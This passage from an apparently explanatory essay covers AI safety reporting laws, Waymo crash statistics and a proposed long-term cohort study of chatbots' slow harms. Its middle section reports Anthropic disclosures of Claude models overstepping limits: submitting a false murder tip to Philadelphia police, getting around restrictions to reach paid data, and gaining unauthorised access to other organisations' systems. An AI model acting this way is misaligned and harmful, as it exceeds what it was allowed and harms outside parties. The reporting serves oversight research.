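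From July 2027 these operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what procedures they have for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The report may contain nothing else. The final law omits three requirements from an earlier draft, described in an analysis by the California Legislature: counting how often operators detected suicidal thoughts, counting how often the chatbot raised the subject, and regular independent audits.

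A count of referrals will be hard to interpret. One million referrals could mean that a million people received one each, or that 20,000 people received 50 each. The number could rise because more people use chatbots, because operators have become better at detecting distress, or because chatbots are making people worse. The law also lets people sue over injuries caused by violations, for at least $1,000 per violation. Lawsuits can reveal internal records, but the implant verdicts showed that they are a poor way to find out what causes an illness.

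None of these laws requires a company to report how many people it exposed alongside the number it may have harmed. The European Commission can consider a model's number of registered users when deciding whether to apply the stricter rules, but this is separate from incident reporting. According to IRMI, a report in New York must give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Regulators will therefore be unable to calculate a rate of harm, just as the FDA could not from its implant reports.

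### What companies do voluntarily

Companies know much more about their users than these laws require them to disclose. Anthropic voluntarily used a privacy-preserving tool for Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Claude conversations, and OpenAI voluntarily estimated how many of its users were in distress.

Anthropic has also let outside partners use its usage data to study their own questions, through a system called Anthropic Insights. The partners tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, before anyone applied them to conversations with Claude. Anthropic's staff gave technical help and checked the proposals for legal risk. They wrote that they did not steer partners based on whether the findings would make the company look good.

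This makes the research more independent, although Anthropic still controls the data. The partners also see only conversations, not what happens to people outside them.

Some companies release a model in stages, giving it to a few people first and widening access as they learn more. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November. A few months may be long enough to discover misuse, but not harms that take years to appear. Staged release could still help researchers if companies chose the first users at random, because those still waiting would form a comparison group. But with so many rival products available, many of them would use another chatbot.

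### How quickly companies find a problem

Companies also publish reports of their own models' misbehaviour. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes several kinds, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around restrictions to reach data that required payment. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world effects and that it wanted to publish such reports more often.

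One case gives a rough idea of how quickly these problems are discovered. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a form to say it might have information about a killing. The police did not know until Anthropic told them on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam.

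The fake murder tip that an Anthropic AI model sent to Philadelphia police went unreported for 81 days. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic may have discovered the tip some time before reporting it, so detection took at most 81 days.

The American laws would not have made Anthropic report any sooner. Nobody was hurt, so the tip was not a critical safety incident under California's law, and New York's law was not yet in force. Even when these laws apply, the reporting deadline starts when the company learns of an incident, so a company that is slow to look for problems does not miss the deadline.

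In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A fourth case, from January, took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a further set, and found the case when it examined those in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as severe.

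These incidents should have been easier to find than a slow harm, because each was a distinct event during the company's own work and the company had records of what its models did. A harm that affects a million users leaves many more traces than one false tip, but each trace may look like ordinary use.

### What counting exposure makes possible

A company can establish much more about safety when it counts exposure. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, knows how far its cars have driven and how often they have crashed. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

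The distance needed for such a comparison depends on how rare the harm is. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, calculated the distance for road deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. That would take 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

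Waymo's 270 million miles are close to the first of these distances. We would expect human drivers to have about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would barely show that Waymo's cars were no worse. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths in the figures that Kalra and Paddock used, so we would expect human drivers to have about 200 injuries. An 82% reduction from a number that large is not due to chance.

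Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers it treats as comparable. The analysis also covers only the outcomes the company counted. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so a count of injury crashes would not include these incidents.

Crashes are also easier to study than slow harms because they happen immediately, so Waymo does not have to stay in touch with its passengers. To make a similar claim about loneliness or mental illness, an AI company would have to follow its users for years and compare them with similar people who did not use the product.

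### A study that could detect slow harms

Such a study would start with a registered cohort, a group of people whom researchers list at the start and then follow regardless of outcome. An independent research body should recruit them from the general population, because many people use several companies' chatbots. Suppose the study follows 60,000 people for five years, half of whom use chatbots heavily and half lightly or not at all. The researchers are looking for an illness that 25 in 100,000 people develop each year, roughly the rate of new psychotic disorders.

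Researchers would expect about 38 cases among the light users and, if heavy use doubled the risk, 75 among the heavy users. The study would then have a more than 90% chance of detecting the difference. If heavy use raised the risk by half, that chance would be only about 50%. A cohort of this size is therefore suited to finding large increases in rare illnesses, or smaller increases in common ones.

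Before enrolling anyone, the researchers should publish the outcomes they will measure and the size of effect that would matter. They could start with loneliness, dependence on chatbots, how well people perform a skill without AI, and newly diagnosed mental illness. Naming these outcomes in advance prevents anyone from choosing the most reassuring one afterwards. But nobody studying implants in the 1990s had the lymphoma on such a list, so the study should also record each diagnosis separately and let doctors report illnesses that seem unusual.

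The comparison group is the most urgent part because each year it will become harder to assemble. Heavy and light users differ in many ways, so the researchers should also run a randomised trial. They could recruit 4,000 adults who hardly use AI, pay a randomly chosen half to avoid chatbots for a year, and give the other half free access and encouragement to use them. If 85% stayed in the trial and followed the instructions, the trial would have just over 80% power to detect a difference in loneliness of 0.1 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues found a change of that size when people gave up AI for two weeks.

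Some people would not follow the instructions. If a third of those paid to avoid chatbots used them as much as the other group did, the measured difference would shrink by about a third, and the trial would need more than twice as many people to detect it.

Schools and hospitals could also check for slow harms when they introduce AI. An organisation that plans to introduce an AI system at 40 sites could do so in random order over two years, and test how well pupils or staff perform without AI at every site before, during and after the change. Many organisations introduce new systems gradually anyway, so most of the extra cost would be for the tests.

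With each participant's consent, companies would supply daily minutes of use, the model version and the features used. The research body would link these to questionnaires and medical records in a secure facility. Outside researchers could apply to an independent panel for permission to analyse the data, and they should be free to publish without the companies' permission.

The study also needs rules for when to act on its results. If researchers tested four outcomes every year for five years at the usual 5% level, a harmless product would have about a 64% chance of failing at least one of the 20 tests, assuming the tests were independent. Researchers running drug trials commonly act early only on a difference that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 times, and apply the usual 5% level at the end. This makes early false alarms rare, but researchers must wait longer for evidence of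 a modest harm.

Crossing that threshold should require companies to limit the harm, for example by warning users or restricting long sessions, but not necessarily to withdraw the product. The researchers also need a rule for when to stop if they find little or no harm. They might stop studying loneliness once the upper limit of the confidence interval for the effect fell below 0.1 standard deviations. Critics could then dispute whether 0.1 was low enough.

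Penalties for missed follow-up should be automatic and grow with each missed target, unlike the FDA's all-or-nothing threat to withdraw approval of implants. The target could be the 85% follow-up rate that FDA officials recommended. A fixed fine can be too weak, since a company might prefer to pay SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation if the study cost far more. Companies should pay for failing to deliver data, and the research body should lose part of its funding if it loses contact with too many participants.

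The cost would be manageable for large companies. At an assumed $200 per person per year, the cohort would cost $60 million over five years. Paying 2,000 people $40 a week for a year, the rate Zhao and colleagues paid, would add about $4 million. The total is about 5 cents for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Regulators could charge each company in proportion to its number of users, so small developers would pay little and no company would choose its own researchers.

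Privacy is a more serious difficulty. People could lose jobs or relationships if a file linking their chatbot use to their psychiatric diagnoses leaked. Records of how long people use a chatbot reveal far less than their conversations do, so the study should collect transcripts only from participants who separately agree. People must also be free to refuse or leave. The most isolated people may be the most likely to do so, and the study would then underestimate the harm. The Dutch implant register includes everyone who does not object, but that approach would be much harder to justify for private conversations than for operations.

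Models will also keep changing during the study. If each version lasted ten weeks, as one recent version of Claude did, a company would release 26 in five years. Even if all the heavy users used that company's chatbot, their 150,000 person-years would come to about 5,800 per version, roughly the size of the Minnesota implant study. At the normal rate, the researchers would expect only one or two cases of the rare illness per version.

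Researchers would therefore have to group versions with similar features, such as a memory of past conversations, a realistic voice or a limit on long sessions. Companies add these features at different times, so researchers could compare people who had a feature with people who did not yet have it. This approach would still probably miss a rare harm caused by a single short-lived version.
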